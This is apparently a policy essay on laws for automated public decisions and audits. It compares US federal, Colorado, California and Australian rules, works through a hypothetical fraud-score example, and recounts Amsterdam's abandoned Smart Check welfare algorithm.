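American rules mostly specify a type of decision and then cover software based on its role in that decision. They can therefore cover uses that nobody thought of when the rule was written. It is difficult to define how much influence a system must have on a decision before the rule applies, and lawmakers have set very different thresholds.

Federal agencies follow an April 2025 memo from the Office of Management and Budget, M-25-21, which applies extra rules to "high-impact" AI. This means AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to government services. If a federal agency ran the fraud score and its caseworkers signed nearly every order to stop payment for a score of 80 or more, the score would clearly be a principal basis for those decisions.

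The agency would then have to test the system before use, write an impact assessment, monitor the results, train its staff, and give people a way to appeal. Someone who did not help build the system must review the assessment, but that reviewer can work for the same agency. The memo gave agencies a year to comply and required them to stop using noncompliant high-impact AI. It also lets an agency's chief AI officer waive a requirement. The memo does not cover state agencies, so it does not protect the claimant in the example.

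The Algorithmic Accountability Act would put a similar duty on large companies. Members of Congress first introduced the bill in 2019 and most recently reintroduced it in 2025, but it has never passed. Companies would do their own assessments of the effects of software used in important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing, credit and health care. They would send summaries to the Federal Trade Commission, which would publish some of that information. Government agencies would be exempt.

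California's rules for businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions are already law. The state's privacy regulator completed them in September 2025, and businesses must comply with the main duties by January 1, 2027. They must tell people in advance, explain the technology on request, and in many cases let people opt out or appeal to a person. They must also assess the risks and report to the regulator, but don't have to publish the assessment.

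The California rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. They don't apply if an employee understands the software's output, considers it along with other information and has the authority to reach a different result. This is a sensible description of real human review, but the business is the first to judge whether its employees meet it, and a hurried employee can have the authority to disagree without ever using it. The rules cover businesses, not California's own agencies.

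### Colorado's new law

Colorado set the lowest threshold. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers software if its output is more than a trivial factor in an important decision and affects the outcome. The employer in the earlier example needs no audit in New York City because it gives the software score only 30 percent of the weight, but it would have duties to the applicant in Colorado.

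The law covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public benefits. It defines the technology broadly enough to include software that follows rules written by people. When a covered decision goes against someone, the organization must send them a plain description of the decision and of the software's role within 30 days. The person can ask for the software's name and version and the kinds of data it used, and can correct false information. They can also request a review by a trained person who looks at the primary evidence and does not simply accept the software's output.

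These rights are useful, and the definition of human review requires much more than a signature. But an organization must provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable," and it does not have to correct a score or a prediction. A rejected tenant could get a wrong eviction record removed, but could not demand a new score if the program had calculated a bad one from true facts.

The new law does not require an audit either. Colorado's original AI law of 2024 came closer by requiring reasonable care and yearly impact assessments, but the new law drops both, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Organizations must keep records for three years to show that they complied, which could help an investigator, but nobody has to calculate error rates.

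The fraud score shows the largest gap. The law's list of covered subjects includes public benefits, but a separate clause excludes activities related to technology for preventing fraud. The agency would have a strong argument that this clause excludes its score. A claimant's lawyer could answer that stopping someone's income is a decision about benefits, even if the software is meant to prevent fraud. A court might agree with the lawyer, but the European Commission's draft clearly covers the score because it names this use as high-risk.

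Another clause in the same law already lets organizations withhold information that would compromise a legally required fraud-prevention program. So even if legislators worried about helping people evade detection, the law could have given honest claimants a notice and a human review without revealing the points for each feature.

Two further details could exclude public agencies from the law. It defines a deployer as a "person doing business in Colorado," which does not clearly describe a state benefits office. It also exempts most decisions by organizations that the federal health privacy law covers, including state Medicaid programs. The law might therefore not cover errors like those that denied Medicaid to cancer patients in Colorado two decades before it passed.

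Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so people cannot sue under it. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, as ArentFox Schiff notes, but organizations usually get 60 days to fix a problem first. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming it would need four-tenths of one employee. That would not pay for a $150,000 examination like the one in the earlier example.

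### Federal pressure on state laws

Colorado's original law never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and a federal magistrate judge suspended enforcement at both sides' request, according to LawFuel, a legal news site. The governor signed the replacement on May 14, 2026. It applies to decisions from January 1, 2027, though xAI's lawsuit could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

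The Trump administration wants to override state AI laws more generally. GLACIS (2026), a company that sells AI compliance services, lists three steps the administration has taken: an executive order of December 2025, a Justice Department task force set up to challenge state laws, and a White House proposal of March 2026. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, and GLACIS reported in June that there had been neither.

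The federal pressure may have had an effect anyway. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) describes the federal campaign and Europe's postponement as part of the concern about overregulation that led Colorado to reconsider. Legislators also had objections from within the state, so it is hard to know how much the federal campaign contributed. When a law may be blocked or replaced, companies have a reason to put off paying for compliance, and claimants and applicants can lose a right before anyone has used it.

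### Australia's plans after Robodebt

Australia still has no general law on automated government decisions, despite the warning from Robodebt. The royal commission on Robodebt recommended in July 2023 that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a new or expanded agency to audit them, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. The government accepted the recommendation to consider a framework.

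Three years later, on July 20, 2026, the government announced that it would develop one, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported that the attorney-general will lead the work, which is meant to make federal agencies' decisions "fair, accurate and transparent." The announcement did not settle which systems the framework will cover or whether anyone will audit them.

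Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on September 7. Her page on the bill, *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), argues that the delay is still harming people. Bills from members outside the government rarely become law in Australia, though they can push ministers to act.

A smaller duty starts on December 10, 2026, when organizations must state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their programs use and what types of decision those programs make, according to techpartner.news' *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026). Under such a rule, a person with a Robodebt notice could have learned from the policy that a computer was comparing tax and benefit records, but not that it was averaging annual income, which was the mistake.

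Robodebt, the scheme that prompted Australia's new framework, calculated debts by simple division, a rule written by people. If the framework copies a definition of AI that leaves out such rules, it will not cover Robodebt.

### Finding the systems

An agency can apply these definitions, whether by comparing a program with a list, scoring it or judging its effect, only if the office in charge knows the program exists. The office may not know about the fraud score, for example, if a caseworker's supervisor bought it as an add-on to ordinary claims software and nobody described it as automated decision-making.

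New York City has been trying to count its AI systems for years. In 2023, the state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, examined city agencies including the police, the schools, the child welfare agency and the buildings department, and criticized the "incomplete and ad hoc" way they managed AI. When his office checked again in 2026, the city had written definitions of AI, set up a steering committee and begun assessing risks, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). But it still had no complete inventory and no formal process for complaints from the public.

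The city relies on agencies to report their own tools, and some risk assessments are voluntary. A spokesperson pointed out that the city's latest yearly report lists a record number of tools, but nobody can tell without an independent count whether reporting has improved or agencies are just using more tools. The city council has ordered the creation of an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, due by June 2026, to evaluate the tools and receive complaints. City Hall later said the budget included six positions for the office, but had announced little else by the time of the report.

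An auditor can estimate how many systems an agency's list omits by checking it against a separate source. Suppose a city's inventory has 300 systems. The auditor searches the city's purchasing records and finds 60 automated decision systems, of which 45 are in the inventory, or 75 percent. If the inventory includes the same share of the city's other systems, the city has about 400 in total (300 ÷ 0.75), and about 100 are missing from the inventory. This estimate is probably too low, because a spreadsheet that an employee built at home would not appear in the purchasing records and would also be less likely to appear in the inventory. The city council could still use the estimate to ask about missing systems.

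An inventory also needs the right details. A useful entry for the fraud score would list the decision, the vendor, the version, the cut-off, the number of people suspended each year and the date of the last independent check. If the entry were only "claims management software", a reader could not learn from it that the program stops people's income.

No law compared here requires an independent auditor to examine a benefits agency's fraud score and publish the findings. Canada's directive comes closest, with its published expert reviews.

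| Law or policy | Who checks | Independent? | Published? | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (benefits systems) | Vendor, and the agency for effects on rights | No | Summary in a database | High-risk duties start December 2, 2027 |
| Canada's directive | Department, plus experts from level II | Partly | Yes, though few assessments are available | Yes |
| US federal memo M-25-21 | Agency | Reviewer may be a colleague | Assessments need not be | Issued April 2025, with a one-year deadline |
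| Algorithmic Accountability Act | Company | No | In part | No, only a bill |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Nobody has to | No | No | Applies from January 1, 2027 |
| California privacy rules | Business | No | No | Yes, but main duties are due by January 1, 2027 |
| Australia's framework | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | No, still in development |

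## Can an audit take the place of a hearing or of a public decision?

Even if a law required an independent audit of the fraud score, and the agency passed, some honest claimants would still lose their benefits. Voters might still doubt that the state should score claimants at all.

### How a system can pass and still wrong someone

Suppose the agency pays benefits to 100,000 people. It suspends 2,000 of them, of whom 800 are honest, and it misses another 1,200 who are committing fraud. That makes 2,000 mistakes in 100,000 decisions, so an auditor could truthfully report that the system is 98 percent accurate. Yet 40 percent of the people the agency suspends are honest. The accuracy figure is high mostly because it includes the 96,800 honest people the agency leaves alone.

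The auditor also can't identify most of the 800. If she reads a random 200 of the 2,000 suspended files, she will find about 80 honest claimants, and the agency can pay them. She will have a good estimate of how many are left, about 720, but someone would have to read every remaining file to find them.

The people who appeal are not typical, so a hearing officer who knew only the 98 percent figure might overestimate how often the agency is right in the cases that are appealed. If half of the 800 honest claimants and a tenth of the 1,200 dishonest ones appeal, the claimant will be in the right in 400 of the 520 appeals, or 77 percent.

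In *The Automated Administrative State*, Calo and Citron (2021) describe the case of Rahinah Ibrahim, an architect and academic whom the US government wrongly put on its No Fly list in 2004. The authorities arrested and detained her, then refused to let her return to the United States, where she had lived legally for twenty years. It took ten years for a federal judge to conclude that she should never have been on the list. Even if an auditor had found during those years that 99.9 percent of the names belonged there, the finding would not have helped her return.

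### What an audit can add to a hearing

An error rate is most useful to a claimant when it describes cases like hers. Suppose the auditor finds that 350 of the suspended claims would have scored below 80 without the points for a shared bank account, and that 300 of those 350 claimants were honest. The shelter resident is one of the 350, because her score would fall from 84 to 59 without those points. Her lawyer can show the hearing officer that the score was wrong for six in seven people in her position, and the officer should then ask the agency for other evidence.

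Her letter from the shelter proves that she is honest, but the figure still does not, because 50 people in the same group were committing fraud. For the same reason, the agency should not be able to use a good audit as evidence against her.

An audit trail gives a claimant the facts of her own case, including which version of the software scored her claim, how many points each fact added, and whether the caseworker opened her file before signing. It also lets the agency find everyone else the same rule affected and reopen their cases. Calo and Citron mention a Michigan woman whom the state's unemployment agency wrongly accused of fraud ten times because of the same mistake, and who had to protest each accusation separately. With a record of the rule behind each accusation, the agency could have withdrawn all ten after her first protest.

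### A right to test the decision

Most people cannot get evidence of this kind unless they sue. In *Beyond Explanation* (2026), Matthew Stewart, an independent researcher, proposes "evidentiary rights" that would apply as soon as software has played a material part in a decision against someone. His example is a loan applicant whom a lender rejects for too little credit history and too much debt. She knows the reasons, but she can't check the lender's figures, compare her treatment with that of similar applicants, or find out whether correcting a mistake would change the result.

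Under the proposal, she would have 30 days to ask for access to a testing copy of the software. She could submit up to 50 altered versions of her own application and see the score for each. The lender would have to use the version that made the decision, but would not have to reveal the code or the training data.

In another of Stewart's examples, a 58-year-old job applicant scores 0.42 when she needs 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and her score rises to 0.71. This gives her grounds for an appeal, in which the employer must justify the difference, but it does not automatically get her the job.

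Any of four results would be enough for an appeal:

- The change reverses the outcome.
- It moves the person's rank by more than 15 percentile points.
- It moves the rank by more than 5 points when the person was within 10 points of the cut-off.
- At least three changes have effects that fit a known pattern of discrimination.

Regulators would decide which changes should not affect a decision, such as a different way of writing a name. People who didn't know what to test could ask for a standard set of 10 to 15 queries.

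A right to an explanation leaves the organization to choose what to tell the person, while Stewart's right lets her run tests of her own choosing. An explanation of the shelter resident's fraud score might mention the shared bank account. With a test, she could add that the account belongs to a shelter and see whether her score changes. If it stays at 84, or if the form has no place to enter that fact, she has evidence that the software ignores the information that clears her.

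The claimant could not run the test herself, though, because Stewart would allow access to fraud detection systems only through an intermediary such as a licensed representative. This caution makes sense because as few as 41 queries can reveal every point value in a simple scoring system, so a limit of 50 queries would not keep it secret. But a claimant who has just lost her income would need a representative she could afford. Stewart suggests publicly funded testing services, which someone would first have to set up.

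Companies could also cheat by making the testing copy behave better than the real system, as carmakers have done on emissions tests. Stewart proposes that regulators make unannounced checks with unusual queries. An auditor could also check for this by running identical claims through both systems.

#### How good is the evidence for it?

Stewart collected 168 legal cases about automated decisions from 2012 to 2025. In the cases that had ended, people who obtained evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 (93 percent), while those who obtained none succeeded in 1 of 11. Four people received detailed explanations but no evidence, and all four lost.

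Stewart warns that these numbers do not show that access causes success, since lawyers tend to take cases they can prove. His method also weakens the comparison. He included regulators' cases if they ended in a consent decree, a settlement above $50,000 or a formal finding, and he counts most of these results as successes. In borderline cases, he recorded partial access if people could make a specific claim about how the software behaved, which people with strong cases are more likely to manage.

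His procedural argument does not depend on the numbers. He argues that a person should lose because the evidence is against her, not because the other side kept it.

### Who should have to prove what after a failed audit?

Stewart would also shift the burden of proof to the organization. If it has lost the records of a decision, whoever hears the appeal should assume that the records would have helped the person appealing. If a test shows a suspicious difference, the organization would have to explain it.

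A failed audit calls for a similar shift. Once an auditor has found that four in ten suspensions are wrong, it is unfair to make each claimant prove her innocence, especially because the agency holds the files. Many honest claimants also never appeal, and if only a quarter of the 800 do, the other 600 will go unpaid.

But if the agency had to treat every suspended claimant as honest, it would be wrong about 1,200 of the 2,000. A reasonable compromise would be to give the agency 30 days to support each suspension with evidence other than the score, and to make it resume payment where it can't. For the 350 people whom the shared-account rule pushed over the cut-off, it should resume payment immediately and investigate afterward, because six in seven of them are honest. If each file takes three hours at $50 an hour, reviewing all 2,000 would cost $300,000. The 800 honest claimants have already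 lost $800,000, at $1,000 each in late fees and borrowing.

The burden should shift only when the auditor has found wrong decisions. Six Dutch government algorithms failed the Netherlands Court of Audit's basic requirements because the agencies could not show that the algorithms were under control. Such a failure would justify a deadline for producing the missing documents, but it would be a poor reason to reverse thousands of decisions that may be correct.

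### Stopping, correcting and repaying

Michigan eventually did much of what should follow a failed audit, but only after a lawsuit. In a settlement in early 2017, the unemployment agency agreed to stop collecting money from everyone MiDAS had accused of fraud and to review all those findings without requiring people to appeal first. By August it had reversed 64 percent of the cases it reviewed, according to Calo and Citron, and it promised refunds of $21 million.

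An agency can easily stop a system that people can manage without. For example, it can switch off a fraud score and keep paying claims while caseworkers look for fraud in other ways. But if the faulty software calculates everyone's payments, switching it off would leave everyone without money, so the agency should return to an earlier version or correct the affected cases by hand.

Correcting the rule doesn't change past decisions, so the agency also has to run old claims through the corrected software. It should tell everyone whose result changes, including people who never complained. Letters won't reach some of them, especially shelter residents, who move often. If the agency knows what it owes someone and has their current bank account, it should pay them before sending an explanation.

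Returning the benefits may not repair the harm. Some of the people Michigan accused declared bankruptcy or lost their homes, and Calo and Citron cite an estimate that the total financial harm may exceed $100 million, almost five times the promised refunds. An agency that stops collecting as soon as an auditor reports a serious fault will have much less to repair.

### Does automation weaken the case for expert agencies?

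Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, and Citron argue that automation threatens more than the rights of individual claimants. Citron's 2008 article asked how to restore due process when software makes decisions. She and Calo now ask why agencies should keep their power if they no longer use the abilities that justified it.

The US Constitution gives the power to make laws to Congress, which hands much of the detailed work to agencies. The usual justification is that agencies have expertise that legislators lack and can adapt when circumstances change. In the Arkansas case, the software cut an amputee's home care because he had no "foot problems." Officials admitted in court that they did not know how the system worked, and in many instances neither they nor their partners had the expertise to find its errors. Calo and Citron argue that if officials only pass on a vendor's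 results, legislators could hire the vendor themselves.

They distinguish this from hiring private contractors, which governments have long done. A nurse who works for a contractor can still use her judgment, give reasons and notice that a patient has lost a foot.

Opponents of government agencies could use this argument to call for abolishing them. Calo and Citron reject that conclusion because many people depend on agencies, and because legislatures pushed agencies toward automation by underfunding them. They argue that agencies should adopt technology only when it strengthens the reasons for having agencies. One possible example is software that the Charlotte-Mecklenburg police in North Carolina used to identify officers at risk of misconduct.

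The argument is convincing about Arkansas but weaker against an agency that writes its own software, understands it and can change it within a week. Most of the examples come from lawsuits against states, and Calo and Citron acknowledge that the systems involved are probably among the worst. An auditor could find out how widely the criticism applies by asking officials to explain a sample of decisions and correct a planted error. But if the auditor ends up understanding the software better than the officials do, the agency still lacks the expertise it lost.

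### What should be open to public debate?

Ragnedda and Ruiu propose a "power test" to accompany the usual tests of fairness. The test covers who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits, who bears the errors, and who can contest a decision. They warn that an audit without these questions can become "bias laundering," in which officials turn a political choice about what to predict into a technical target, an auditor checks the system against that target, and the public hears that the system has passed.

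Asking who benefits could change how people see the fraud score. Suppose it saves the agency $500,000 a year in staff time but costs honest claimants $800,000 in late fees and borrowing. The claimants' losses don't appear in the agency's accounts, so the agency could call the software a success even though it costs the public more than it saves.

Ragnedda and Ruiu would add the test to existing impact assessments and purchasing reviews, so it would not need a new regulator. They also want the people affected to have a say in a system's purpose before anyone uses it. An auditor can establish who chose the purpose and who bears the consequences of the system's mistakes, but has no special authority to decide whether the purpose is good.

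*Making Algorithms Public* (Geiger, Tandon and colleagues, 2024) makes a related distinction between "matters of fact" and "matters of concern," terms from the philosopher Bruno Latour. A statistician can test whether a coin is fair by tossing it repeatedly, but the results can't establish whether people ought to settle a question that way. Geiger and colleagues examined four attempted audits and found that each led to a dispute the auditors' measurements could not settle.

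In the Gender Shades audit of 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. The programs were much less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. A follow-up audit two years later found no significant gaps in the same systems. But some critics of police surveillance had never wanted better facial recognition, because they expected the police to use it mostly in minority neighborhoods.

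ProPublica's audit of COMPAS led to a dispute over error rates, and it also raised the question of whether a defendant's liberty should depend on his answers about his childhood.

The researchers who audited pymetrics under a contract with the company declined to judge whether its games were a sensible way to choose employees. The company then advertised itself as independently audited. Other researchers objected, and the conference that had published the audit introduced rules on disclosing conflicts of interest.

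ShotSpotter sells police departments a network of street microphones that detects sounds like gunfire. The company offered the American Civil Liberties Union a confidential look at its code but no data, and the organization declined. The MacArthur Justice Center later reviewed 21 months of police records and found that 86 percent of responses to ShotSpotter alerts ended with no reported crime. According to a response that the company paid for, someone could have fired a gun even if the police filed no report. That is true, but it also makes the system very hard for outsiders to check.

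Geiger and colleagues count only Gender Shades as a success by the usual standard, because the companies fixed the fault. They think all four audits helped the public question the technology and the institutions using it, though the COMPAS audit did so only partly. They suggest that a body such as the Federal Trade Commission could collect code, data, internal debates and testimony from affected people, so that others can keep raising new questions.

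All four cases drew wide public attention, so they can't show that a typical audit starts a debate. The standard of success is also generous, since ShotSpotter's refusal to cooperate counts toward success because it motivated activists. A claimant who can't pay her rent needs someone to settle the facts of her case this month, and an open-ended debate won't help her in time, though it might help later claimants.

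### Can an audit make a bad practice look acceptable?

Geiger and colleagues warn that institutions can use a narrow audit to silence objections. In 2020, the Just Mathematics Collective made a more radical argument about policing. It asked readers to imagine scientists in the mid-nineteenth century offering slave catchers better technology to make their work more humane, which would have given slavery an "utterly unearned patina of humanity and legitimacy." The Collective takes the same view of mathematicians who improve police algorithms. Its boycott has no conditions for ending because it would not accept working with the police under any conditions.

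The Collective was writing about supplying the police with mathematics, and the letter it supports also asked for public audits. But its objection applies to some audits too. If a city council hears that a predictive policing program has passed an audit, its members may stop asking whether the police should have such a program.

One reply is that the practice usually continues whether or not anyone audits it. Without the MacArthur Justice Center's count, the public would have had to rely more on reports that ShotSpotter paid for. Critics of the mathematicians' boycott made a similar argument in the *Notices*.

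If the law required an audit before a system could be used, the system would stay out of use if every competent auditor refused to audit it. More likely, the agency would find a less careful auditor. A critical auditor therefore usually does more good by accepting, as long as she can choose her questions and publish her findings. She can also refuse to give a verdict of "passed" and state that her figures are not enough to decide whether the practice should exist.

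This would not satisfy the Collective, which objects to policing as such. It openly calls its position political, and no measurement of an algorithm could change that position. An elected body can consider that objection in a separate vote, with the audit as part of the evidence.

### How Amsterdam dropped its welfare algorithm

Amsterdam tried to do almost everything that critics of earlier systems had recommended. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, software to select welfare applications for investigation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city consulted experts, tested for bias and chose a type of model whose predictions are easy to understand. The model used 15 facts about each applicant and left out sex, age and nationality. The city hoped to save €2.4 million a year and investigate fewer people.

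The city also consulted its Participation Council, a committee of 15 that includes benefit recipients and their advocates. Their criticism persuaded the city to use fewer facts and to drop age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued." It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) understates this opposition, crediting the council with "valuable input on the design and use of this algorithm."

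Amsterdam decided that its welfare fraud model would be fair if it wrongly flagged the same share of all applicants in each group. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* says the first model failed this test, wrongly flagging 17.7 percent of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7 percent of Dutch ones. Dutch applicants did worse by another measure, because 40 percent of the flags on them were mistaken, compared with 33 percent for non-Dutch applicants.

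To correct the first gap, the city reweighted the past cases used in training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to those from people with non-Western nationalities and more to those from people with Western nationalities. It did the reverse for applications that had not deserved investigation. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

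The city then tried the new model on real applications in the summer of 2023. In the Dutch government's algorithm register, it had promised to determine afterward "whether this way of working is better for Amsterdam citizens." It was not better. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications and led to more investigations than before, but hardly improved the chance that an investigation would find a problem. The bias had also reversed. The model was now 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others.

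Lighthouse Reports thinks the city set the cut-off too low. More than half of the cases in the training data deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of investigations, but the change in the direction of the bias is harder to explain.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he had decided to stop the pilot. Some of the staff had wanted another year to improve the model. He later said that it would have been very hard to justify a pilot with so much bias, and that some parties would rightly have criticized him.

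Groot Wassink made this decision based on the city's own measurements, knowing that he would have to defend them to the elected council. The council did not make the decision itself. Its members had learned about Smart Check only in March 2023, the month in which the city had planned to start the pilot, and one of them, Elisabeth IJmker, complained that the city was informing them when it should have asked them to vote. Press coverage did not force the decision either, since the journalists published their investigation a year and a half later. The case is good evidence that a small-scale test can stop a system early when the person in charge has to answer to elected politicians, but it also shows that those politicians may hear about the system late.

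IJmker said the city's many checks had obscured political questions, such as when profiling is justified. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, asked why it didn't build software to find people entitled to welfare who had not applied. The city could have discussed both questions before it spent roughly €500,000 on the project.

After the pilot, Amsterdam went back to having caseworkers choose whom to investigate. The city's own analysis had found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often than others. The city promised a report on bias among its staff, but by June 2025 had postponed it several times.
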